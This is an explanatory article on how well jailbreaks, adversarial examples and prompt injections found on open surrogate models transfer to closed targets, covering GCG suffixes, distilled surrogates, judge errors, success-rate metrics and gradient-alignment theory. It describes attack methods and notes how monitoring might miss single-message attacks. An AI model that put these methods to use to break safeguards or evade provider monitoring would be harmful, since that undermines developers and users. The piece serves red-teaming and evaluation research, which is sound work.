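# How well attacks found on surrogate models predict vulnerabilities in the real target

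## What is a surrogate model, and why attack it instead of the target?

A security tester runs an open-weight language model on her own machine. The developer has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so she can examine everything that happens inside it. She finds a piece of text that makes the model answer requests it normally refuses, and she wants to know whether another company's chatbot, whose weights are secret, has the same flaw. The chatbot is her target, the model or deployed system whose vulnerability she wants to assess. The open model is her surrogate, a model that she can inspect or query freely and that stands in for the target. If she sends the same text to the chatbot unchanged, she is making a transfer attack. Such attacks often work, because models that learn similar tasks from similar data tend to share weaknesses, but they also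 often fail, and researchers have been trying since 2013 to work out when an attack will transfer.

She has white-box access to the open model, which means she can see its weights and internal activations, but only black-box access to the chatbot, where she sees just the inputs and outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box attacks more strictly in its catalogue of attacks on AI. Under its definition, the attacker also knows the training data, which publishers of open weights often don't release. NIST calls anything between white-box and black-box "gray-box".

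Three kinds of attack recur in this field. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but a neural network classifies the second as a yield sign. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse, like the text in the tester's case. Indirect prompt injection targets AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task step by step using tools. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, to make it act against its user. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. Researchers usually measure all three kinds of attack by attack success rate (ASR),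 the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model.

### Early history

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and reported the first evidence that they carry over from one model to another. They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves, trained separate networks on each half, and altered test images until one network misread all of them. A network trained on the other half misread only 5.9% of these images, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. With stronger alterations the figure rose to 43%, while noise of matching strength stayed at 2.7%. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called this transfer the most intriguing fact about such inputs. Two studies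 from 2016 turned it into a practical attack. Papernot and colleagues trained a local network using only the answers of a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, and the hosted classifier misread 84.24% of the adversarial examples they built on the local one. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed that the surrogate and target can be different kinds of model. With logistic regression, a simple statistical model, as the surrogate and 800 queries to each target, they fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google on 96.19% and 88.94% of inputs. The researchers had set up all these hosted classifiers themselves through the companies' services.

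*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) extended the tests to large networks, photographs of a thousand kinds of object, and Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data the researchers did not know. Attacks built on a single network readily caused some error in another network, but when the researchers chose the wrong label in advance, at most 4% of attacks produced that label on another network. Attacks built on several networks at once worked better. On Clarifai, 76% of these images received labels unrelated to their true content and 18% received a label close to the chosen one, compared with 57% and 2% for images built on one network. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to chatbots. The researchers searched for suffixes, strings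 of text added to the end of a harmful request, that would make small open models, chiefly Vicuna, comply. They then tried the suffixes on closed models with 388 new requests. At least one of four suffixes worked for 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4, 66.0% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2. Those models are long out of date, but later work has taken up the question of why the success rates differed so much.

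### Four kinds of surrogate

The easiest surrogate to obtain is an unrelated open model. Liu and colleagues attacked Clarifai using public networks whose labels were quite different from Clarifai's, and they sent it no queries to build a surrogate. Such a surrogate can be expected to share only the general task and some training data with the target. An attack that succeeds on the target is therefore striking, but a failure is hard to interpret because the target may be robust or may simply differ from the surrogate.

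Some developers of closed models also publish open ones. Google, for instance, releases the weights of its Gemma models but not of its Gemini models. An open model from the same developer may share data, methods and safety training with the target, which makes it an attractive surrogate. The developer knows how much the two models share, but outside testers usually have to guess.

A third option is an earlier version of the target. Outsiders mostly access old versions through the same kind of paid interface as new ones, so they still can't see the internals, but they can use attacks people have already found. However, the developer may have changed the very thing being tested. Zou and colleagues found that the same suffixes worked on 2.1% of requests to Claude 2 and 47.9% of requests to claude-instant-1, a model from the previous generation.

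The remaining kind is a copy that the tester makes by distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. The MetaMind attack shows that such a copy can be made from little data and can produce successful attacks even if it is only moderately accurate. In one version, Papernot and colleagues drew 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad and asked the target to label them. They trained a local network on the labels, computed the direction of change to each image that would most shift the network's answer, moved the images a step in that direction, and sent the new images to the target for labelling. Each round doubled the collection, to help map where the target switches from one answer to another. After six rounds, the copy classified only 67.00% of standard test digits correctly, yet 78.72% of the adversarial examples made on it fooled the target. A copy that started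 from 150 standard test images reached 81.20% accuracy and yielded the 84.24% already mentioned.

A target language model will not provide harmful answers to train a surrogate on. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, instead used only the target's answers to about 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in refusals that the surrogate had produced before this training, so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. Jailbreaks built on the distilled surrogate worked better on the target than jailbreaks built on the surrogate before distillation. The targets were open models, so the researchers could check how closely the surrogate matched the target internally.

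NIST cites proofs that a model cannot be recovered exactly through queries, and that even building a functionally equivalent one is computationally prohibitive in general. The four kinds of surrogate also overlap. Vicuna was an open model from outside OpenAI, but its makers had trained it on ChatGPT's responses. Zou and colleagues suggest that this partial distillation may explain why their suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5, which makes their result weaker evidence about unrelated surrogates than it first appears.

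### The target is a system

The tester's open model is a bare model, while the company's product usually has several parts added around its model. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's input. Filters may screen the input before it reaches the model and the output before it reaches the user. The model may be able to search the web, read files or run code. The company also monitors accounts for suspicious use.

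Any part of the target system can make results on a surrogate misleading. Zou and colleagues noticed what appeared to be a content filter in Claude's chat interface, which in many cases blocked a request before the model could produce anything. The programming interface (API) to the same model had no such filter, so a transfer rate measured on one interface may not hold for the other. Tests on a surrogate can also miss weaknesses in the target. An agent that reads web pages is open to indirect prompt injection, but a tester who types requests into a bare model will not find that weakness, however closely the surrogate resembles the model inside the agent.

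Monitoring is a different obstacle because it responds to patterns of use over time. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in API traffic and tools that detect coordinated activity across many accounts. The company points out that a prompt may look harmless alone but become suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times. Such a system may miss an attack that needs only one message, while an attacker who needs thousands of attempts would lose the account. Tests on a private surrogate won't reveal this difference, because the attacker can make any number of attempts there.

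The developer can also change any part of the system without notice. Zou and colleagues told the affected companies about their results before publication and expected the published examples to stop working.

### Why not test the target directly?

Given these gaps, testing the target directly is often better when testers can do it. One reason they use surrogates is that many of the strongest attack methods need gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of the input would shift the model's output. Computing gradients exactly requires the model's weights. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method of Zou and colleagues, uses gradients to shortlist promising replacements for the pieces of a suffix, tries a batch of them, keeps the best, and repeats. In their main single-model experiments, each run had 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, so the search for one suffix took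 about 256,000 trials. Running that many trials is routine on a tester's own hardware, but sending them to a commercial service would be expensive and conspicuous.

Attackers can fool a classifier without its gradients, and NIST reports that recent query-based methods typically do so with fewer than 1,000 queries. But queries cost money, count against quotas and draw attention, so even early work tried to reduce them. A tester who starts with *n* images and doubles the collection for *ρ* rounds, as in the MetaMind attack, needs *n*·2^*ρ* queries. Papernot and colleagues proposed doubling only for the first *σ* rounds and then adding a fixed number *κ* of images per round, which reduces the total to *n*·2^*σ* + *κ*(*ρ* − *σ*). With 100 starting images and six rounds, doubling for three rounds and then adding 100 images in each later round reduces the total from 6,400 queries to 1,100. They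 found that this reduced the surrogate's accuracy only slightly.

Distilling a surrogate from the target may also break the provider's terms of service. Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of breaching its terms by extracting Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An auditor who distils a target to test it has a different purpose and works on a far smaller scale, but she uses the same technique, and her traffic may look much the same to a detector. Anthropic also says it has tightened verification for security research programmes because fraudsters had exploited them.

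People outside the company that developed a model sometimes have no access to it, so they can only test a surrogate. For example, Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and an unreleased model has no public interface.

### The attacker's question and the auditor's

An attacker needs only one attack that works, so she can try many and discard the failures. In the experiments on GPT-3.5, the best single short suffix succeeded on 47.4% of requests, while trying up to four suffixes in turn succeeded on 86.6%. A surrogate is good enough for her if it supplies a few attacks that work on the target, no matter how many others it misses.

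An auditor wants to know how many flaws the target has and whether she has overlooked any. If *S* is the set of attacks that succeed on the surrogate and *V* is the set that succeed on the target, an attacker needs only one attack in the overlap, *S* ∩ *V*. The auditor needs to know the size of *V*, including the attacks in *V* that lie outside *S*. These missed attacks fail on the surrogate but would succeed on the target, so an auditor who sends the target only what worked on the surrogate will never find them.

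Zou and colleagues got harmful output from Claude 2 by putting a preparatory exchange before the request, although an auditor who saw only the 2.1% success rate might have declared the model nearly safe from this family of attacks. With GPT-3.5, one of them reworded each request that had resisted the suffixes, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then succeeded. These were adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to how the system behaves; a suffix carried over unchanged is a static attack. Successes in a static test prove that the target has flaws, but a low success rate doesn't set an upper limit on how many it has.

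Researchers most often want a surrogate test to give them the transfer rate, which is the share of attacks successful on the surrogate that also succeed on the target, or |*S* ∩ *V*| / |*S*|. Because it counts only attacks in *S*, it doesn't measure how many attacks succeed on the target but not on the surrogate.

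## What does a transfer rate measure?

Suppose a tester has 1,000 attacks and, unusually, can try every one of them on both the surrogate and the target. In this invented example, 300 attacks succeed on the surrogate and 95 on the target:

| | Succeeds on target | Fails on target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on surrogate | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Fails on surrogate | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |

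Suppose we run the same 1,000 attacks on both models, and 300 succeed on the surrogate and 95 on the target. The attack success rate (ASR) is then 30% on the surrogate and 9.5% on the target. Of the 300 attacks that succeed on the surrogate, 60 also succeed on the target, so the transfer rate is 20%. The transfer rate is hard to interpret without the base rate, which is the target's ASR over the whole set. Dividing the transfer rate by the base rate gives the lift, here 20/9.5, or about 2.1. An attack that worked on the surrogate is therefore roughly twice as likely to work on the target as a random attack from the set. A lift of 1 would mean that success on the surrogate doesn't help predict success on the target. Sensitivity is the share of the attacks that succeed on the target that also succeed on the surrogate, which is 60 of 95, or 63%. The other 35 (37%) are missed attacks.

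Testers usually run an attack on the target only if it worked on the surrogate. This fills in the first row of the table and leaves the second row blank, so a 20% transfer rate is consistent with different targets. If none of the 700 untried attacks would work, the base rate is 6%, the lift is 3.3 and the surrogate reveals all of the target's flaws. If 140 of them would work, the base rate is 20%, the lift is 1 and the surrogate misses 140 of the target's 200 flaws. The tester cannot tell these cases apart without trying some of the attacks that failed on the surrogate against the target.

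Angell and colleagues could fill in both rows because all their models were open. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, ran the resulting 10,329 attacks on each of 20 models, and collected ten responses per attack, or more than 100,000 responses per model.

Even in a complete table, the numbers depend on how the tester ran the test as well as on the two models. They can change a lot when the tester keeps the same models and changes only the procedure.

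### Which attacks enter the set

Testers who start with strong attacks get higher transfer rates than those who start with every attack they can think of. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates from a public competition, counting every attempt, including beginners' failures. For the transfer test, the researchers replayed only attacks that had already broken at least one model, and the success rates were much higher, as they expected.

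A transfer rate also depends on the requests used in the attacks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier evaluation. Models in that evaluation had complied with 31% to 52% of the requests without any attack. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, the researchers found only one where an answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

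An attack will always transfer if it contains a request that every model answers. If 40 of the 60 attacks that succeed on both models in the example contain such requests, removing them leaves 20 successes out of 260, and the transfer rate drops from 20% to 7.7%. Near-duplicate requests also distort the rate. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 in Zou and colleagues' AdvBench dataset, so a weakness on that topic can count 24 times.

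### One attempt or the best of many

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same attack can fail once and succeed the next time. A tester who collects several responses can report their mean score or their maximum. Angell and colleagues use both, calling the mean over ten responses a jailbreak's strength and the maximum its success.

The average success rate per attempt can differ greatly from the share of attacks that work at least once in several attempts. An attack with success probability *p* works at least once in *K* independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If each of 100 attacks has a 20% chance of working on each attempt, the average success rate is 20%, but about 89 of the attacks will work at least once in ten attempts. If 20 attacks always work and 80 never do, both figures are 20%.

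Chouldechova and colleagues show how comparing attack success rates (ASRs) can mislead when the number of attempts differs. An earlier paper had reported an ASR of 89% on a Llama 2 model for Generation Exploitation, a method that samples responses under many different settings, against 31% for GCG. However, the 89% came from the best of 392 responses per request, and the 31% from a single response. Over 392 attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance overall. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a smaller Llama 2 model requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The requests came from an earlier evaluation in which the best jailbreak scored 88%, with a similar but not identical judge.

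How testers count attempts can change which attack looks better. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed the ranking of two jailbreak methods by changing the number and arrangement of attempts.

Researchers can count an attack as successful if any of several attempts works, which suits an attacker who can retry freely, or they can allow only one attempt, which suits an attacker who cannot. A transfer rate involves this choice twice, once for the surrogate and once for the target. Allowing ten attempts on the surrogate and one on the target will lower the rate, because many of the attacks tried on the target will have worked only once in ten attempts on the surrogate. Reversing these numbers will raise it.

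### The judge

A judge can overlook real successes or count failures as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect of these errors on a single-attempt ASR as

expected ASR = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*),

where *α* is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. In their example, two systems each have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs. The ASR nevertheless comes out at 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different mistakes on each. They point to a real case in which two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models. A surrogate and a target from different developers may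 well differ in this way.

False positives inflate the measured attack success rate most when the target is robust. Suppose the true success rate is 2%, and the judge correctly labels 90% of successes but also labels 5% of failures as successes. The expected measured rate is then 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are false.

A stricter judge lowers the ASR on both models, but it can raise the transfer rate. If stricter judging cuts the 300 surrogate successes in the example to 200 and the 60 shared successes to 50, the transfer rate rises from 20% to 25%. Researchers studying image attacks face the same problem when they set a threshold for success.

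Researchers don't agree on what counts as success. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the criteria used in well-known jailbreak papers, which range from the absence of refusal phrases to a breach of a company's safety policy. It puts GCG in the group that checks for refusal phrases, so some of the successes that Zou and colleagues counted may have been useless answers.

How much the choice of judge matters depends on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open models. Attacks that use languages with little training data had an average attack success rate of 96.0% when the judge only checked for refusal keywords. The rate fell to 2.7% when a language model scored the responses using the StrongREJECT instructions.

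Souly and colleagues had developed StrongREJECT after a similar experience. Another team had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried this, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. Their judge gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by how specific and convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

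where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two scores run from 0 to 1. They compared it with human ratings of 1,361 responses. Searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. The phrase search also ranked jailbreak methods in roughly the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, against 0.85 for StrongREJECT. Not every judge exaggerates: OpenAI's moderation tool understated harmfulness by 0.16.

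Later work also found inflated rates. *GuidedBench* (2025) used separate scoring guidelines for each harmful question, and the best jailbreak method reached only about 30%, although earlier papers had reported more than 90% for some methods on older benchmarks. Part of that drop may come from the questions, which were new. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) isolates the effect of the scoring procedure by running six procedures on the same judge model. Their results still differed substantially in how well they matched people's judgments, and the best procedure broke each request into smaller criteria before scoring the answer.

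StrongREJECT has weaknesses too. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human raters reviewed 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful and considered many of them harmless. Their standard for harm was not especially strict, since they counted instructions as harmful even if the instructions would fail in practice. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other automated judges did little better than chance. Judges are therefore unreliable on the cases that decide an ASR. The result doesn't show that they are useless on ordinary responses, because the selection left out everything StrongREJECT had marked as safe, including most plain refusals. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a verdict that the human raters rejected.

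Repeated sampling makes false positives more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, an attack that produces 100 harmless responses has a 63% chance of at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests Best-of-N, a method that makes small random changes to a request and can try up to 10,000 times. On a small Gemma model, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after correction for the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful.

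Many studies try to reduce false positives by having a second judge check the successes. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, did this with a panel of five models and noted that the panel could not recover successes the first judge had overlooked. Replaying only the surrogate's successes similarly misses attacks that failed on the surrogate but would work on the target, so a study that does both can miss flaws at two stages.

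### How good are the answers?

Even an answer that looks harmful and detailed may be wrong. This is hard to check for something like bomb-making instructions, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse biology or mathematics questions, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked whether the answers were correct. They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

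jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy,

counting only questions that the jailbroken model answered. A model that falls from 80% to 40% has paid a tax of 50%. Attacks with similar success at getting past refusals had very different taxes. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, cost little accuracy. Methods that rewrite the request, such as PAIR, in which a second model keeps revising it until the target gives in, reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%.

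Instructions to refuse mathematics are an artificial safeguard, so Nikolić and colleagues also tested the safety training that Claude 3.5 Haiku already had. They reworded school mathematics problems to be about things like bombs, which made the model refuse 92.8% of them. To check that strange wording alone did not cause errors, they also wrote versions about harmless subjects, such as unicorns, and kept only the problems whose harmless version the model solved.

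Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models using five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed maximum reasoning. These figures favour the attacker because the researchers tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best result.

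When the surrogate is weaker than the target, a complicated jailbreak may produce nonsense on the surrogate and a correct answer on the target. A tester whose judge requires a useful answer will then record a failure on the surrogate and never try the attack on the target. She will miss fewer attacks if she uses a lenient judge on the surrogate and a strict one on the target, since a false positive on the surrogate only adds a query to the target. However, the resulting transfer rate isn't comparable with rates from studies that used one judge throughout.

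### Attacks that fail the second time

Dziemian and colleagues found that many of their successful attacks failed when they reran them on the same model. Randomness in the model's responses explains part of this. Selection makes the effect larger, because a set of successful attacks always includes some that succeeded by chance.

Suppose 100 attacks each work 80% of the time on the surrogate and another 900 each work 10% of the time. Trying each attack once produces about 80 + 90 = 170 successes. If the tester reruns those 170 attacks once on the same model, she can expect 64 + 9 = 73 of them to work, or 43%. A target identical to the surrogate would therefore show a transfer rate of 43%, and a reader who expected 100% would wrongly conclude that the two models were very different.

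A transfer rate is easier to interpret next to the rerun rate and the target's ASR under no attack. In the two-by-two example, suppose the tester reruns the 300 successful attacks on the surrogate and 150 work again, a rerun rate of 50%. She also sends the target the plain requests behind those 300 attacks, and it complies with 12, or 4%. The transfer rate of 20% is then about a third of the way from the no-attack rate to the rerun rate, since (20 − 4)/(50 − 4) is about 0.35. If the target had complied with 20% of the plain requests, the attacks would not have raised its overall compliance rate.

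The three rates are comparable only if the tester uses the same requests, the same number of attempts and the same judge for each. For instance, comparing a best-of-50 transfer rate with a single-attempt no-attack rate would be misleading, given how much resampling alone raised the success of plain requests on Llama 2. The transfer rate can also exceed the rerun rate, because attacks may succeed more reliably on a target with weaker safeguards than the surrogate's.

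### Three things to predict

A tester may want to know whether a particular attack will work on the target, which kinds of attack or harm the target is most vulnerable to, or how the target ranks among other models. A surrogate can predict one of these well and another poorly.

Transfer rate, lift and sensitivity all concern particular attacks. Angell and colleagues use another measure for the same purpose, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It measures how often an attack that works on the target had a higher average score on the surrogate than an attack that fails on the target. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Unlike the transfer rate, the AUROC includes attacks that did poorly on the surrogate, so those attacks must also be tested on the target.

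A surrogate may identify the most dangerous kind of attack without predicting which individual attacks will work. For example, if 30 of 100 role-play attacks succeed on each model, but only 5 of 100 attacks that disguise the request in code do, the surrogate correctly shows that role-play is the greater danger. But if the successes within each kind overlap only by chance, the surrogate's results don't help predict which role-play attacks will work on the target. The lift for all 200 attacks would still be about 1.5, only because role-play attacks are more successful on both models. A tester who wants evidence about individual attacks should therefore calculate the lift within each kind.

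Models share some weak points and differ in others. Souly and colleagues used StrongREJECT to score 37 jailbreak methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. One method averaged 0.74, 0.74 and 0.72 on the three models, while another averaged 0.23, 0.70 and 0.05. Models can also differ in the kinds of harmful request they are most vulnerable to. Franco found that Claude Opus 4.8 was most vulnerable to requests about phishing and ransomware, and the newer Fable 5.1 to requests about psychological manipulation.

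Ranking the target requires results for several models, and errors that differ between models can change the order. Errors that raise every model's ASR by the same amount don't change the ranking, although they would make an estimate of the target's actual ASR too high. The threshold for success can also affect the ranking. When Franco counted a response as harmful if at least one judge on his panel said so, Opus 4.8 had a slightly higher ASR than Fable 5.1, at 10.4% against 9.9%. When he required all the judges to agree, Fable 5.1 had the higher ASR, at 4.1% against 1.4%. A third model, Fable 5, had the lowest ASR at every threshold.

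## Why would an attack on one model work on another?

A lift above 1 means the surrogate and the target share weaknesses. For a small change to an input, a short calculation shows how much of an attack's effect carries over to the target and which properties of the two models affect that amount.

### Gradient alignment

An image classifier's loss measures how wrong its answer is, so an attacker wants to change the image to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss points in the direction that raises it fastest, and the gradient's length gives the rate. Let *s* be the surrogate's gradient at some image and *t* the target's. A small change *δ* to the image raises the target's loss by about *δ*·*t*, which is found by multiplying *δ* and *t* entry by entry and adding the results.

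Suppose the attacker may make a change of length *e*. She can't see *t*, so she moves the image a distance *e* in the direction of *s*, which is the best small change against the surrogate. Then *δ* = *e* × *s*/|*s*|, and

rise in the target's loss ≈ *e* × (*s*·*t*)/|*s*| = *e* × |*t*| × cos *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with white-box access to the target would move along *t* itself and raise the loss by about *e* × |*t*|. The transferred attack therefore achieves a fraction cos *θ* of the effect of the best white-box attack. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this result. Many image attacks limit the change to each pixel instead of the total length, which alters the formula slightly, but alignment matters there too.

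If the cosine is 0.25, the transferred attack must be four times as large to match the white-box attack, provided the approximation still holds at that size. A cosine of 0.25 is far above chance. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.002 in absolute value. This helps explain why attacks from another network affected the networks of Szegedy and colleagues, while random noise of the same size hardly did.

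The formula multiplies the target's sensitivity, |*t*|, by the alignment, and a surrogate test measures only their product. A target with a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.1 responds to the transferred attack exactly as a target with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 1 does, but a white-box attacker could raise the first target's loss ten times as much.

The result does not depend on the length of the surrogate's gradient, so a surrogate that is hard to fool can still supply a good direction for attacking another model.

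### The surrogate's complexity

Demontis and colleagues add a third factor to sensitivity and alignment, which is how much the surrogate's loss varies with its training data. Retraining a complex model on a fresh sample of similar data may move the peaks in its loss. An attack that climbs one of these peaks relies on a quirk of that surrogate, so it probably won't work on other models.

They tested these ideas on six kinds of classifier, including small neural networks, that distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 others, without querying the target. Each kind had a simpler and a more complex version, mostly set by the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple during training. The simpler versions were harder to attack directly because their gradients were smaller, but they were better surrogates on average.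 Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it. The cosine between gradients correlated with the ratio of transferred to white-box success, as expected from the formula. A test on Android malware detection gave similar results.

These measurements have limited use for an auditor. Computing the cosine requires the target's gradient, which is not available in a closed system. Gradient length is also a poor guide to vulnerability across different learning algorithms. In the digit test, the classifier with the longest gradients was not the most vulnerable.

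Attacks can transfer even to a target that has no gradient. Random forests, which classify an input by passing it through many yes-or-no rules, were vulnerable to attacks made using most of the other digit classifiers. One tree had a rule that tested whether a pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On the malware data, where the attack could change only a few features, the forests were much more robust.

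In practice, a white-box attack isn't always stronger than one transferred from a surrogate. Demontis and colleagues also studied poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data, and some of these did more damage when built on a surrogate than on the target itself. A smoother surrogate can help the search find a better attack, so a failed white-box search doesn't rule out a successful transfer.

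### Room for error

An attack doesn't need perfect alignment because the region of inputs that fool a model is broad. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that up to 1/*α*² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least *α* with a gradient, as long as the input has that many dimensions. For example, *α* = 0.2 allows 25 directions. On a network for handwritten digits, they found an average of 44 perpendicular changes per image that fooled the surrogate, about 25 of which also fooled a second, deeper network. With a pair of convolutional networks, the usual design for images, the numbers fell to 15 and 2.

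They also measured how far an image must move before each model changes its answer. In the direction of the attack, the surrogate changed its answer after an average distance of 1.64, and the target's switching point was only 0.32 away from the surrogate's. An attack of length 5 passed both points. Training the target to resist adversarial examples increased the gap to 0.63, which was still too small to stop such an attack.

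A tester who stops at the smallest change that fools the surrogate will see less transfer than one who uses the whole permitted change. Demontis and colleagues therefore used the whole permitted change, looking for the images that the surrogate misclassified with the most confidence.

### Shared brittle features

The calculation does not explain why two separately trained models should have aligned gradients. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the models learn the same predictive but brittle patterns from their data.

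"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive, meaning it tends to point to the right class. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every image. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is brittle. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, brittle or not. Two models that learn the same brittle feature will both fail when an attack reverses it.

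To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a random class for each photograph, altered the photograph imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. Most of the new labels would look wrong to a person. The researchers then trained a new classifier on this dataset and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. The imperceptible alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify real photographs.

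A stricter version of this dataset rules out the explanation that visible features leaked a little information into it. The researchers gave every class a fixed wrong label, so a classifier relying on visible features would learn to answer incorrectly. The classifier trained on this version still reached 43.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues connected this to transfer by training five network architectures on relabelled images made with a sixth network, a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones to which the ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred most often. The theory predicts this pattern, though five architectures are a small sample. They also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and found them useless for training a good classifier. Brittle shared features thus seem to explain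 the attacks that transfer, though not every adversarial example.

### Accurate models that don't share attacks

If transfer depends on shared features, attacks on one model should not work on another that relies on different features, even if both models are accurate and vulnerable to attack. Tramèr and colleagues constructed such a case. They trained a linear model, which adds up weighted pixel values, and a quadratic model, which can also multiply pairs of pixels, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of attacks transferred between them.

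The researchers then altered two pixels in the centre of each image so that they had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The product of the two pixels therefore identified the digit perfectly. The quadratic model learned to use this product, while the linear model, which cannot multiply pixels, ignored it. Small changes still fooled each model, but the attacks no longer transferred in either direction. An attack on the quadratic model changed the signs of the centre pixels, and an attack on the linear model changed the shape of the digit. An attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both models.

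The altered digits are artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether real data behave this way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found something similar when they varied the training objective. Besides supervised learning from labels, they used three methods that learn from unlabelled images: matching different versions of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They built one dataset from the brittle features of a supervised classifier and another from robust features, and trained a model on each dataset with each method. On CIFAR-10, all four methods reached at least 0.791 of their accuracy on ordinary images when they used the robust features, but the worst reached only 0.307 with the brittle features.

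Adversarial examples also transferred well between three different architectures that had all learned from labels, but poorly between models with the same architecture and different training objectives. Li and colleagues conclude that brittle features are shortcuts particular to a training method, not real features of the images. This contradicts Ilyas and colleagues' broader claim about brittle features, but it is compatible with their explanation of transfer among models trained the same way. A tester who picks a surrogate only because its architecture resembles the target's may therefore be matching the less important property. The experiments used small image classifiers, so they don't show how much differences in safety training affect transfer between chatbots.

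### Robust models as surrogates

Adversarial training trains a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues interpret it as a way to stop a model from relying on brittle features. An attack on such a model has to change robust features, such as visible shapes, which most other accurate classifiers also use. Robust models should therefore be good surrogates, although they are harder to fool.

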